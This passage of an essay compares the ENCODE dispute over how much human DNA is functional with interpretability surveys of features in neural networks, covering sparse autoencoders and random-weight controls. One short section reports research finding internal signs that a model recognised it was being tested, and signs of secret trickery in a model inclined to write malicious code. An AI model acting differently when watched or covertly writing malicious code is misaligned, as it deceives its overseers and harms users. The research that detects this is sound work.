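The history also gives some reason not to read too much into a low share explained. In 2010 the variants geneticists had identified explained only a sixteenth of the heritability of height. The approach was sound but the samples were too small, though some critics concluded that the whole approach had failed. A young field that has explained little of a neural network may be in the same position, but nothing in genetics shows that it is.

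A share of variance is an average, which makes it especially unsuitable as a measure of safety. Consider a variant that one person in 100,000 carries and that makes its carriers 21 cm shorter, three standard deviations. It explains

$$\frac{1}{100{,}000}\times 3^2 = 0.009\ \text{percent}$$

of the variance in height, so a study could account for 99.99 percent and miss it. For the carriers it is the most important fact in their genome. A harmful behaviour that a model shows on one input in 100,000 would likewise hardly affect any average taken over ordinary inputs, and it is the sort of thing that people inspecting the model would most want to find.

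## Surveys of genome activity and the ENCODE dispute over function

Association studies show roughly where the variants behind a trait lie, but not what most of them do. Another approach is to record what cells do with each stretch of DNA. The largest effort of this kind is the Encyclopedia of DNA Elements, or ENCODE, which NHGRI started in 2003. In September 2012 its members announced that they could assign a biochemical function to about 80 percent of the human genome. Critics put the functional share nearer 10 percent. The two sides disagreed about what makes a piece of DNA functional, and hardly at all about the measurements.

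### What ENCODE measured

The project spent its first four years testing methods on 1 percent of the genome and turned to the rest in 2007, according to *A User's Guide to the Encyclopedia of DNA Elements (ENCODE)*. By 2012, 442 scientists had run 24 types of experiment on 147 types of cell, according to National Geographic's *ENCODE*. They studied three cell lines most thoroughly: one from a leukaemia, one of white blood cells and one of embryonic stem cells. They ran only a few of the experiments on many of the other cell types.

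In most of the experiments, researchers use a chemical, an enzyme or an antibody to isolate particular pieces of DNA or RNA, sequence them, and have a computer find where in the genome they came from. The ENCODE Project Consortium (2012), in *An Integrated Encyclopedia of DNA Elements in the Human Genome*, counted a segment as functional if it encoded a defined product, such as a protein or an RNA molecule, or gave a reproducible biochemical signal. The main signals overlapped a good deal.

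| Signal | How researchers detected it | Share of the genome |
|---|---|---|
| RNA copies | Sequencing the RNA found in cells | 62 percent |
| Chemical marks on histones, the proteins that DNA winds around | Pulling out marked histones, with their DNA, using antibodies | 56.1 percent |
| Loosely packed DNA | Mainly cutting with an enzyme that works best on loose stretches | 15.2 percent |
| Attached regulatory proteins | Pulling out 119 different proteins, with their DNA, using antibodies | 8.1 percent |
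| Any ENCODE element, in at least one cell type | Adding up all the results | 80.4 percent |

The figure for RNA is high partly because cells copy genes from end to end, including long stretches called introns, which they then cut out of the RNA copy and usually destroy. Protein-coding genes occupy about 40 percent of the genome, but the parts that remain after the introns are removed occupy about 3 percent. Most of the RNA that ENCODE detected came from inside or near genes, so much of the 62 percent is intron.

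Some histone marks indicate DNA that a cell has packed away and is not using. Without RNA and the broad histone regions, the total falls from 80.4 to 44.2 percent of the genome. The strictest count, which included only sites where a regulatory protein appeared to touch the DNA, came to 8.5 percent.

The total also depends on how many types of cell the researchers examined. In a typical cell type, about 1 percent of the genome was loosely packed enough for the enzyme to cut easily. If each of 125 cell types had opened a different random 1 percent, the combined share would have been

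$$1-0.99^{125}\approx 72\ \text{percent}$$

compared with the 15.2 percent that ENCODE found. Cells evidently open many of the same places again and again, so the signals are not random measurement errors. That doesn't establish that the places do anything useful, since a sequence could attract the same protein in every cell by accident.

### How 80 percent became the headline

Newspapers mostly understood "functional" to mean useful. The New York Times reported that at least 80 percent of the DNA once dismissed as junk was active and needed. Ewan Birney, who coordinated the analysis, soon answered complaints in *Response on ENCODE reaction* (Birney, 2012). He conceded that with hindsight the consortium could have used different terminology, though he thought the public had correctly learned that the genome is full of activity. One reader replied that a geographer could likewise define a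 mountain as any hill over 100 metres, which would be precise but would make most of the world's land mountainous.

Birney also gave lower figures on his blog. He put the share of the genome that is functional under strict, classical definitions at 8 or 9 percent, and expected this to reach about 20 percent once researchers had tested more proteins and cell types. He explained that he had first wanted to announce 80 percent together with a conservative 20 percent, but worried that two percentages would be hard to follow. If the consortium had led with 20 percent, there might have been little dispute. David Comings, one of the first geneticists to write at length about junk DNA, had suggested in 1972 that about 20 percent of the genome's letters are in active use.

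Supporters of junk DNA had claimed that useful DNA outside genes makes up a small part of the genome, not that there is none. *The Case for Junk DNA* (2014) lists kinds that biologists had known about for decades, including promoters, enhancers, genes for working RNA molecules, and the repeats that protect the ends of chromosomes.

### The critics of 2012 and 2013

Graur, Zheng and colleagues (2013) made the angriest reply, in *On the Immortality of Television Sets*. Mutations occur throughout the genome. When one damages a useful stretch, its carriers have fewer surviving children on average, so the damaged version tends to disappear. Biologists call this purifying selection, and without it the damage would accumulate. Estimates at the time put less than 10 percent of the genome under purifying selection, so for ENCODE to be right, at least another 70 percent would have to be both functional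 and immune to damage. The title compares this to expecting a television set to keep working for a million years without repairs.

Graur's team also accused ENCODE of a logical error. Active enhancers carry certain histone marks, but it doesn't follow that everything with those marks is an enhancer. Similarly, every working gene produces RNA, but RNA can also come from DNA that does nothing for the cell.

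Doolittle (2013), in *Is junk DNA bunk?*, imagined running ENCODE's tests on much larger genomes, such as the lungfish's. If the number of functional elements were about the same as in humans, most of a lungfish's DNA would be junk or would have some bulk role unrelated to its sequence, such as making the cell nucleus bigger. If the number rose with genome size, either a lungfish is far more complicated than a person or ENCODE's definition of function includes many elements that biologists would not normally call functional. Doolittle also acknowledged that a larger genome might spread the same functions over more elements.

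T. Ryan Gregory, a genome biologist, made a related point in the comments under Birney's post. A pufferfish has about a tenth as much DNA as a human, and the smallest salamander genome is five times as large as ours. Someone who thinks all human DNA is functional must therefore either call most salamander DNA junk or explain why a salamander needs so much more than a pufferfish.

Mattick and Dinger (2013), in *The extent of functionality in the human genome*, defended ENCODE. They attributed some oversized genomes to polyploidy, in which an organism carries extra copies of its whole chromosome set. Polyploidy explains many large plant genomes, but it is a weaker explanation for the lungfish genome, which sequencing showed to consist largely of repetitive DNA.

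Much of that repetitive DNA, in lungfish and in people, comes from transposable elements, sequences that can copy themselves or move to new places in the genome. They make up about half of human DNA. Some carry genes and control sequences that cells use, so they easily pass ENCODE's tests. According to *On causal roles and selected effects* (2017), these sequences have functions that benefit the elements themselves, not the person who carries them. A few have since become useful to their hosts as enhancers.

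### The consortium's reply

Members of the consortium replied in *Defining functional DNA elements in the human genome* (Kellis, Wold and colleagues, 2014), which compared three ways of finding functional DNA. Geneticists change a sequence and look for an effect on the organism, evolutionary biologists look for sequences that selection has preserved, and biochemists look for molecular activity. Each method misses some functional DNA. For example, researchers have deleted large, highly conserved stretches from mice without seeing any effect, perhaps because other DNA compensated or because laboratory mice never meet the situation in which the stretch matters.

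Kellis and colleagues conceded most of what the critics had said about biochemical signals. The protein GATA1 switches on important genes in developing red blood cells, but it also binds many sites where nobody can detect any effect. Of the genome coverage from RNA whose abundance they could estimate, 70 percent came from RNA present at less than about one copy per cell. Preventing all mistaken copying of DNA into RNA would burden a cell with proofreading machinery, so biologists should expect some useless RNA. Kellis and colleagues concluded that biochemical signals can suggest candidates for functional DNA but cannot by themselves prove function.

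The reply also explained how the measurements exaggerate the amount of DNA involved. A regulatory protein typically recognises 6 to 15 letters, but the tests mark several hundred. ENCODE found 636,336 regions with proteins attached, covering 231 million letters, or about 363 letters each. If the proteins recognised only ten letters in each region, the total would be 6.4 million letters, or 0.2 percent of the genome, instead of the 8.1 percent the survey recorded.

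"Defining functional DNA elements in the human genome" (2014) did not withdraw the 80 percent figure, but it described ENCODE's maps as far more important than any interim estimate of the functional share. That is a fair judgement of the maps, which geneticists use every day to guess how a variant outside a gene might act. It also differs from how the consortium presented its results in 2012.

### Selected-effect and causal-role function

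Philosophers had distinguished two senses of "function" since the 1970s. A part's selected-effect function is the effect that natural selection has kept it for, which for a heart is pumping blood. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but natural selection did not keep them for that. A part's causal-role function is what it contributes to the working of some larger system, whatever its history. The thumping has a causal role in medical diagnosis, because doctors listen to it through a stethoscope.

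Graur's team held that biology should use the selected-effect sense and that ENCODE had used the other. Their example was TATAAA, a short sequence that attracts a protein to the start of many genes. Mutations sometimes produce the same six letters elsewhere by chance, and the protein may attach there too without any further effect. An activity survey records both copies, even though selection maintains only the useful one.

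The selected-effect sense suits the question of why the genome contains what it does. It is also hard to satisfy, which helps keep researchers from inventing a purpose for every molecule. In *The Philosophical Approach*, Doolittle told Gitschier that many genomicists reason like theists who have replaced God with natural selection and still assume that neither would make junk.

However, medicine often needs the causal-role sense of function. A virus that inserts itself into a cell's DNA and causes cancer has no selected-effect function for the patient, but an oncologist needs to know what it does. A variant that causes disease only in old age may almost entirely escape selection, because its carriers have already had their children by then. Selection also takes time to leave a trace, so a useful sequence that arose recently can look like junk in comparisons between species.

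Kellis and colleagues give a real example, a stretch of DNA near the fetal haemoglobin genes to which the BCL11A protein attaches when it shuts those genes down. The gene-editing treatment for sickle cell disease reverses this shutdown. The stretch is hardly conserved in other mammals, at least partly because only primates shut down fetal haemoglobin in this way. It also shows no activity in the standard test for enhancers. A biologist who relied on conservation across mammals would miss it, although it matters a great deal to people with sickle cell disease.

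The Finch and Pea's *So I take it you aren't happy with ENCODE…* (2013) blames both sides, ENCODE for equating activity with function and Graur's team for equating conservation with function. But even the causal-role sense of function does not justify the 80 percent figure, because a causal role is a role in something, and the consortium did not specify what most of its elements contribute to. Protein binding alone does not establish such a role, since a stretch of DNA has a causal role in controlling a gene only if the gene would behave differently without it. Scientific American's *Friction over Function* makes the objection more plainly, noting that a region can bind proteins without affecting human health.

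An activity map adds to the sequence a record of what cells do with it. Without evidence that the active parts make a difference, the map doesn't establish which parts matter (the second level of knowledge) or what each part does (the third), though it gives hints about the third.

### Estimates from comparing species

Biologists can compare species to find useful DNA without knowing what it does, because selection keeps it from changing as fast as the rest. Early comparisons of human, mouse and dog genomes suggested that selection strongly preserves about 5 percent of the sequence.

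Chris Rands and colleagues at the University of Oxford produced the best-known later estimate in 2014. They looked at insertions and deletions, the mutations that add or remove letters. Where selection is absent, these fall more or less at random, so the lengths of the stretches between them follow a predictable curve. Suppose they occur once every 50 letters on average. A stretch of more than 500 letters without one should then be rare, since

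$$e^{-500/50}=e^{-10}\approx \frac{1}{22{,}000}$$

If two species have many more such stretches than the curve predicts, selection has probably been removing the insertions and deletions. The researchers measured this excess for pairs of mammals at different evolutionary distances and extrapolated to humans today. They estimated that selection preserves 8.2 percent of the human genome, with a range of 7.1 to 9.2 percent.

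Only 2.2 percent of the human genome had stayed under selection in both humans and mice since the two lineages split. Evolution replaces useful regulatory DNA quickly, and they estimate that about half of the non-coding DNA under selection was gained or lost within the last 130 million years. The same turnover in protein-coding DNA would take more than a billion years. Kellis and colleagues were therefore right that comparisons of distant species miss a lot of functional DNA, but correcting for this raised the total to only about 8 percent, far below ENCODE's 80 percent.

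In 2023 the Zoonomia project, which compared the genomes of 240 mammal species, estimated that selection has conserved at least 10.7 percent of the human genome. It could individually identify 101 million conserved letters, about 3 percent of the genome. Four fifths of these were outside the protein-coding parts of genes. Half had no annotation in ENCODE's catalogue of likely regulatory elements, even though ENCODE's broad definition of function included a great deal of DNA that is not under selection. Some of the unannotated letters may act only in the embryo, or in cell types that are difficult to obtain.

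The methods still disagree by a wide margin.

| Method | Share of the human genome |
|---|---|
| Any ENCODE signal in any cell type (ENCODE Project Consortium) | 80.4 percent |
| Apparent contact with a regulatory protein (ENCODE Project Consortium) | 8.5 percent |
| Strong conservation across several mammals (reported by Kellis and colleagues) | 5 percent |
| Insertions and deletions, corrected for turnover (Rands and colleagues) | 8.2 percent |
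| Conservation across 240 mammals (Zoonomia) | At least 10.7 percent |
| Studies that correct for other gaps in the comparisons (reported by Kellis and colleagues) | 12 to 15 percent |

*A Statistical Framework to Predict Functional Non-Coding Regions in the Human Genome* (2015) reached an intermediate estimate by combining conservation with biochemical signals. It used 22 kinds of annotation to calculate the probability that each letter is functional, and a third of the genome scored above one half. The model assumed that the annotations were independent once a letter's true status was known. But neighbouring biochemical signals tend to occur together for reasons unrelated to function, so the estimate is probably too high.

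Mattick and Dinger objected that the comparisons are circular. To decide whether a sequence has changed unusually slowly, researchers need a baseline, and they often use old transposable elements, which they assume have no function. If some of these elements do have a function, the baseline is too slow and the estimate of how much of the genome is functional is too low. The objection is sound in principle, but estimates that use other baselines, including letters in protein-coding genes that can change without altering the protein, are also far below 80 percent.

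### The mutation argument

Another way to limit the functional share is to ask how much damage a species can survive. Each child is born with about 70 new mutations. Let $f$ be the functional share of the genome, and suppose that one in ten mutations in functional DNA does harm. The average child then has

$$U = 70\times f\times 0.1$$

new harmful mutations. If mutations fall at random, a share $e^{-U}$ of children have none. For the next generation to be as numerous and as healthy as its parents, each couple needs two such children on average, and so must have

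$$n = \frac{2}{e^{-U}} = 2e^{U}$$

children in total. If 80 percent of the genome is functional, $U$ is 5.6 and a couple needs about 540 children. If 8 percent is functional, $U$ is 0.56 and a couple needs about 3.5, which people managed for most of history. Graur published a fuller version of this calculation in 2017 and concluded that no more than a quarter of the genome can be functional, and probably much less.

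The reasoning is much older than ENCODE. According to *Non-Darwinian Molecular Biology* (2022), population geneticists used similar arguments decades ago to estimate that humans have about 30,000 genes and at most 40,000. That was closer to the real number, around 20,000, than the figures Collins and Venter gave around 2000.

The calculation is very sensitive to its assumptions, because $U$ is an exponent. It assumes that one in ten mutations in functional DNA is harmful, which nobody knows to be true. If the figure is one in fifty, a genome that is 80 percent functional requires only about six children per couple. A defender of ENCODE could therefore answer the objection by saying that few of the letters in most functional DNA matter. But that comes close to the critics' position, because if almost any letter in a stretch of DNA can change without harm, its function depends very little on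 its sequence.

Benjamin Galeota-Sprung, Paul Sniegowski and Warren Ewens raised a deeper objection in 2020. The calculation compares real people with an ideal person who has no harmful mutations, and no such person exists. Everyone carries harmful mutations from earlier generations, and for the purposes of selection what matters is how people differ from one another. If each mutation lowers a carrier's expected number of surviving children by a fraction $s$, the population settles at an average of $U/s$ mutations per person, and the logarithm of reproductive success has a standard deviation of

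$$\sigma=\sqrt{Us}$$

With $U$ = 5.6 and $s$ = 0.001, the standard deviation of log fitness is about 0.075. The fittest person in a billion, six standard deviations above average, would then have $e^{0.45}\approx 1.6$ times the average number of surviving children, or about three if the average is two. If each mutation were ten times as harmful, that person would have about eight, so no one would need to have 540.

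This objection works if harmful mutations mainly put people at a disadvantage against each other, as in competition for limited food. If the mutations kill or sterilise people regardless of other people's genes, the population does need the extra births. Real mutations presumably do some of each. Harmful mutations may also be worse in combination than separately, in which case a single death removes several at once, and some losses happen too early in pregnancy to be counted as children. The mutation argument is strong evidence against a genome in which most individual letters matter, but it can't determine whether the functional share is 8, 15 or 25 percent. Comparisons between species are better evidence for that, because they measure selection directly.

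### Random DNA as a control

Sean Eddy, a computational biologist, thought the ENCODE dispute lacked a control. In a 2013 commentary he proposed a "Random Genome Project", in which researchers would put a few million letters of random synthetic DNA into a human cell and run ENCODE's tests on it. He expected the cell to copy some of it into RNA, attach proteins to it and mark its histones, all reproducibly. If so, those signals in natural DNA would not by themselves be evidence of function.

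Simple arithmetic supports his expectation about proteins. A particular sequence of six letters should turn up by chance, on one strand or the other, about

$$\frac{2\times3.1\times10^{9}}{4^{6}}\approx 1.5\ \text{million}$$

times in a random genome the size of ours. A particular sequence of ten letters should turn up about 5,900 times, and real proteins tolerate several spellings. Most of these sites in a human cell are inaccessible, but there are enough of them for a good deal of accidental binding.

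ENCODE did have a partial control. Its members compared sites where a protein had attached with sites that had the same DNA letters but no protein, and found that the occupied sites had changed less during evolution. This is good evidence that some occupied sites are useful, but the result is an average over thousands of sites, so we can't tell from it how many are.

In 2013 nobody could make and insert long enough pieces of DNA, but by 2024 Brendan Camellato, Jef Boeke and colleagues at New York University had done so with a 101,000-letter stretch of human DNA containing the gene HPRT1. They reversed the order of the letters, which preserves the overall composition but destroys the signals that cells recognise, and put the result into yeast and into mouse embryonic stem cells. The yeast copied the reversed DNA into RNA along its whole length, while the mouse cells copied none of it and packed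 it away under repressive histone marks.

The mouse result goes against part of Eddy's prediction. If mammalian cells leave meaningless DNA silent by default, the RNA that ENCODE detected is more significant than the critics supposed. But repressive marks also count towards the 80 percent, so the reversed gene would have qualified as functional under ENCODE's 2012 definition. According to Kellis and colleagues, more than half of the genome has at least one of these marks in some cell type. The experiment also used only one stretch of DNA in one type of mammalian cell, whereas ENCODE combined results from 147 cell types.

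The same year, Ishika Luthra, Carl de Boer and colleagues at the University of British Columbia tested DNA with no evolutionary history in yeast, and found that cells copied more than 99 percent of it into RNA. For human cells they used a computer model, which predicted that scrambled DNA would often carry the histone marks and loose packing that biologists associate with regulation, but would rarely produce very strong signals. This agrees with Kellis and colleagues' finding that stretches with stronger signals tended to be better conserved. Strong signals are therefore a reasonable guide to function, though weak ones may not indicate any.

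In a 2025 preprint, Brett Adey and Austen Ganley of the University of Auckland described human cells that contain about 35 million letters of DNA from thale cress, a small weed. This DNA evolved to work in plants, yet the human cells began copying it into RNA only somewhat less often per letter than their own non-coding DNA. The result is closer to what Eddy predicted and hard to reconcile with the silent gene in mouse cells. However, plant DNA is not random, and it may contain sequences that happen to suit human proteins. The results may also differ because the experiments used different cells.

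The control was expensive in genetics, and more than ten years passed before geneticists ran it. Researchers who study a neural network can run the equivalent in an afternoon by replacing the trained weights with random ones.

### Where the two sides stand in 2026

ENCODE has narrowed its definition of a functional element. *Expanded encyclopaedias of DNA elements in the human and mouse genomes* (2020) still counts segments that specify a product, but it counts biochemical activity only if the activity has a role in regulating genes or the genome. The paper lists 926,535 candidate regulatory elements, which cover 7.9 percent of the human genome. "Candidate" means that a regulatory role has not been confirmed for every element, and critics had been asking for something like that qualification since 2012. A later version of the list, based on many more tissues, has about 2.35 million candidates.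 At a few hundred letters each, they cover roughly a fifth of the genome, close to the earlier estimates by Birney and Comings.

The critics have not changed their views much. The biochemist Laurence Moran subtitled his 2023 book *90% of Your Genome Is Junk*. John Mattick still holds that most of the genome produces useful RNA, but he bears the burden of evidence because few of those RNA molecules have a demonstrated effect. In June 2026, Ball wrote in Quanta Magazine that gene regulation seems to involve "some and perhaps much" of the DNA outside genes. In the argument's fourteenth year, biologists still have not agreed on a percentage, and they may never do so while they use "function" in two senses.

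NHGRI has shifted funding towards experiments that alter DNA in cells and measure what changes. In 2021 it launched a successor to ENCODE, the Impact of Genomic Variation on Function Consortium, to do this work. Kellis and colleagues had called for such experiments in 2014, because a map of activity does not show whether a protein bound to DNA is regulating a gene or is there by chance.

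## Surveys of features inside neural networks

ENCODE recorded which stretches of DNA were active in which cells. Interpretability researchers have similarly recorded which patterns inside neural networks are active on which texts. They call a pattern a feature if it seems to represent one concept, such as legal language or the Golden Gate Bridge. Geneticists knew what they were surveying because each stretch of DNA has a fixed position, but a feature is usually spread over many units, so researchers have to find it before they can record what it does.

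### Why single neurons and weights resist labels

The obvious things to label are the network's individual units, which researchers often call neurons, but many of them respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition. At each layer the activations form a list of $n$ numbers, and a feature is a direction in that $n$-dimensional space. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the hypothesis as

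$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j f_j$$

where $x$ is the list of activations, $f_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, and $a_j$ is how strongly that feature is present. There are many more features than dimensions ($m \gg n$), but at any moment nearly all the $a_j$ are zero.

A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, $n$ is 2,304. Two random directions in that space typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{2304}$, or 0.02, on a scale where 1 means identical. A later layer can read a feature by measuring how far the activations point in its direction, but every other active feature adds a little interference. If $k$ others are active at strength 1, the interference comes to about $\sqrt{k/n}$:

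$$\sqrt{\frac{100}{2304}} \approx 0.2, \qquad \sqrt{\frac{73{,}728}{2304}} \approx 5.7$$

A feature of strength 1 is easy to detect when 100 other features are active, but it would be lost in the noise if 73,728 were active at once. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at a time. This is plausible for language, because any one sentence involves very few of the concepts a model represents.

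Most feature directions have a small component along any given unit, so the unit is active for many unrelated reasons. A weight connecting two such units affects every feature that involves both, so its effect usually can't be described briefly. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point to exceptions in image networks whose single units had a clear meaning and altered the network's behaviour when changed. They recommend treating the choice between units, features and larger groups as a hypothesis to test in each case.

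### How a sparse autoencoder builds a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Unlike the autoencoder in Mitchell and Cheney's scheme, it has a very wide middle layer, often 16 to 64 times as wide as its input, and each position in that layer is an entry in a dictionary of possible features. The encoder turns the activations $x$ into a list of strengths $z$, and the decoder adds up the matching directions $d_j$:

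$$z = f(W x + b), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_j z_j d_j$$

With so much room, the network could simply copy its input. Researchers discourage this by training it to minimise

$$L = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ scales the penalty. Some newer versions drop the penalty and allow only a fixed number of entries to be active.

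Suppose a layer has just two activations, with values (3.1, 4.0) on a word in a French recipe. The dictionary has three entries: "French" with direction (1, 0), "cooking" with direction (0, 1), and "French cooking" with direction (0.6, 0.8). With $\lambda = 0.5$, three ways of writing the activations compare as follows.

| Description | Squared error | Sum of strengths | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 French + 4.0 cooking | 0 | 7.1 | 3.55 |
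| 5.0 French cooking + 0.1 French | 0 | 5.1 | 2.55 |
| 5.0 French cooking | 0.01 | 5.0 | 2.51 |

The third has the lowest loss even though it leaves out part of the activations, so some reconstruction error is inherent in the method. The example also shows why a dictionary may not match the network's own concepts. The network might well represent French and cooking separately, but training favours the combined entry because it gives a lower loss.

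Different training runs can also produce different dictionaries. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that two dictionaries for the same layer of Llama 3 8B, trained on the same data from different random starts, shared only about 30 percent of their features. In genetics, two laboratories that sequence the same cells get the same genes. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that the broader regions of activation space the features occupy are more reproducible than the individual features, so the dictionaries may differ partly in how they divide the same regions into features.

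### What the surveys have found

The method became popular in 2023, when researchers applied it to small language models and found features for things like DNA sequences and legal terms. In 2024 Anthropic used it on Claude 3 Sonnet, and Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, built a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4. By 2025 people had applied it to a model with 671 billion parameters, according to Sequoia Capital's summary of the interview with Ho, so size is evidently no longer an obstacle to such surveys.

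The most informative recent survey uses a different method. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for concepts that a model is in a position to put into words, whether or not it does so. They studied several of Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each layer $\ell$ they used gradients to calculate how a small change in the activations $h_\ell$ would alter the final layer, and averaged the answer over 1,000 texts:

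$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right]$$

A language model uses a fixed table to convert its final activations into a score for each token (a word or piece of a word). Combining that table with $J_\ell$ gives one direction per token at every layer. Activations that point along the direction for "spider" make the model more likely, on average, to produce that word now or later.

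In one prompt, researchers asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The direction for "spider" was strong in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the directions for "spider" and "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps redirected the answer in 70 percent of trials on 50 such questions. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, and 21, 42 and 49 became prominent in that order across successive layers.

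The method also revealed information relevant to model safety. In some tests of the model's behaviour, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared internally, which suggests that the model had recognised the test. In a model that tended to write malicious code, "secretly" and "trick" appeared.

About 25 of these word-like concepts were active at a time, and they never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variance in the activations. This survey therefore misses the great majority of what the model represents. The readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and the basic method can find only concepts that correspond to a single token. ENCODE's protein survey was similarly limited, because it covered a fixed list of proteins and could not detect any others. A sparse autoencoder has no such list, but its features come without names.

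### Reconstruction error and lost performance

Researchers usually summarise how well a dictionary reproduces the activations as explained variance,

$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. It is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for a dictionary that always returns the average. To find out what the error costs, they put the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$, let the network continue, and measure how much worse it predicts text.

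Gao's team replaced some of GPT-4's internal activations with a reconstruction built from a dictionary of features, and the model's predictions fell to the level of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power. The dictionary had left out much of what GPT-4 had learned.

A common measure of the damage can hide such losses because it compares the damage with the effect of replacing the activations with zeros. Suppose a model's average error is 2.0 normally, 2.3 with the reconstruction and 12.0 with zeros. The reconstruction then recovers 97 percent of the difference between zeros and normal. But the error is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the right word, so a rise of 0.3 multiplies $p$ by $e^{-0.3} \approx 0.74$ on average, a serious decline for a language model.

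Explained variance can mislead because it gives the most weight to large activations, whereas later layers may depend on small ones. Gurnee and colleagues split the model's representation of a concept into a part made of their word directions and a remainder. The word part carried only 6 to 7 percent of the variance. They asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it, then replaced the representation of its choice with that of another item. Replacing only the word part put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials. Replacing only the remainder did so in 5 percent, even after the researchers scaled both changes to the same size. A dictionary that reproduced only the remainder would therefore explain nearly all the variance but almost none of the model's behaviour on this task.

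Sparse autoencoders can also miss rare features. Korznikov's team made artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time, and trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on them. The most common features were active in about one sample in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000, so the most common contributed some 20,000 times as much to the variance as the rarest. All four autoencoders explained 71 percent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, almost all of them among the most common. The fourth recovered 43 percent.

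Unlike real features, the artificial ones were active independently of one another. Still, the test gave the autoencoders the correct number of features and how many were active at a time, which nobody knows for a real network. When the researchers made all the features equally common, the fourth autoencoder found 99.9 percent of them, while one of the others found three out of 3,200. So the choice of algorithm matters a great deal, and explained variance was a poor guide to which dictionary had found the right features.

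### Networks with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the neural-network equivalent of Eddy's random-DNA control in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They built dictionaries for five versions of each model in Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

| Version | What the researchers changed |
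|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Untrained | They used the model's weights from before training |
| Fully randomised | They replaced all the weights with random numbers of similar size |
| Partly randomised | They did the same but kept the trained tables that convert words to numbers and back |
| Noise control | They kept the trained weights but gave each word new random numbers every time it occurred |

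They then took 100 features from each dictionary. A language model read examples of text that activated a feature and wrote a description of the feature. Using only that description, the model judged whether highlighted words in new examples activated the feature. If it was usually right, the feature counted as interpretable.

In many cases, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained network. The noise control scored near chance, so the test was able to give low scores. Since random networks have learned nothing, a good score alone doesn't show that a network learned the feature.

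The likely explanation is that the order comes from the text. Suppose the input is already a sparse mixture, $x = Dz$, where $z$ lists the few things present and $D$ holds their directions. A layer of random weights $R$ turns this into

$$Rx = (RD)z$$

which is the same sparse list with new directions. A sparse autoencoder can then recover $z$ although $R$ means nothing. Real layers also include a non-linear step, but in Heap's small simulations random networks preserved this kind of structure and sometimes seemed to strengthen it. On this account the autoencoder correctly describes a random network, which passes along information about which word it is reading.

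Eddy's experiment puts random DNA into a cell whose machinery evolved, so any signal comes from that machinery. Heap's experiment runs natural text through a random network, so the signal comes from the text. In both experiments, a signal that looks like evidence about the DNA or the network may instead come from the cell or the text.

By contrast, Anthropic's researchers had found in 2023 that interpretability scores differed clearly between trained and random single-layer networks. Another group found in 2024 that sparse autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues accept both results. In their experiments, the gap between trained and random networks narrowed as models grew, and they suggest that useful chess concepts may not be rare in the way that word meanings are.

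They also found a difference that the scores did not reflect. A typical feature in the random networks responded to one or a few words, while features in the trained network's later layers responded to wider sets of words, as features for abstract concepts should. Trained networks therefore probably do contain learned concepts, but the standard score does not distinguish these from features that detect particular words.

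Korznikov and colleagues ran a related control on trained networks, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, by randomising parts of the autoencoder. In one version, each dictionary direction started at random and could turn no more than about 37 degrees during training. This version's features scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder's. It also did about as well (0.73 against 0.72) on a test of precise editing, such as making the model place Paris in Japan while still saying Parisians speak French.

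That version was only partly random, since its directions could still turn by 37 degrees, which leaves room for a good deal of learning. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, and in one comparison explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58. Training the directions therefore helps, but randomised dictionaries came close enough on several tests that a good score is weak evidence that a dictionary captures the network's real concepts. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

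### Active features and used features

A feature can be active and correctly labelled without affecting what the network does next. Hu and colleagues distinguish between information that someone can decode from a network and information that the network uses. They cite work showing that language models encode grammatical properties that are useless for the task the models were trained on.

Gurnee's team gave Claude short passages in Spanish with one of four tasks: name the language, answer a question that depends on it (such as naming a famous author who wrote in it), continue the passage, or say whether the language changes partway through. The model's representation of "Spanish" was about equally active in all four. When the researchers replaced it with the one for "French", the model named French as the language, and its choice of author changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo.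 But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and it still detected when a French sentence interrupted the text.

The model must have used some information about the language to write Spanish, but it evidently did not use this representation of it. The experiment covered only eight passages, though the results were nearly uniform.

In a similar experiment, the model wrapped lines of text at about the right width while no number appeared among its active concepts. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties did not affect the wrapping. When the model was asked how long the line was, number concepts became active and it answered 46. The same swap changed the answer to 65. A survey of active features can therefore include representations that play no part in a task and miss information that the task depends on.

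ENCODE had the same difficulty with GATA1, which binds at many sites with no apparent effect. The problem is worse in one way for the network, because it used the same feature in two tasks but not in two others. A catalogue therefore can't mark "Spanish" as used or unused without specifying the task.

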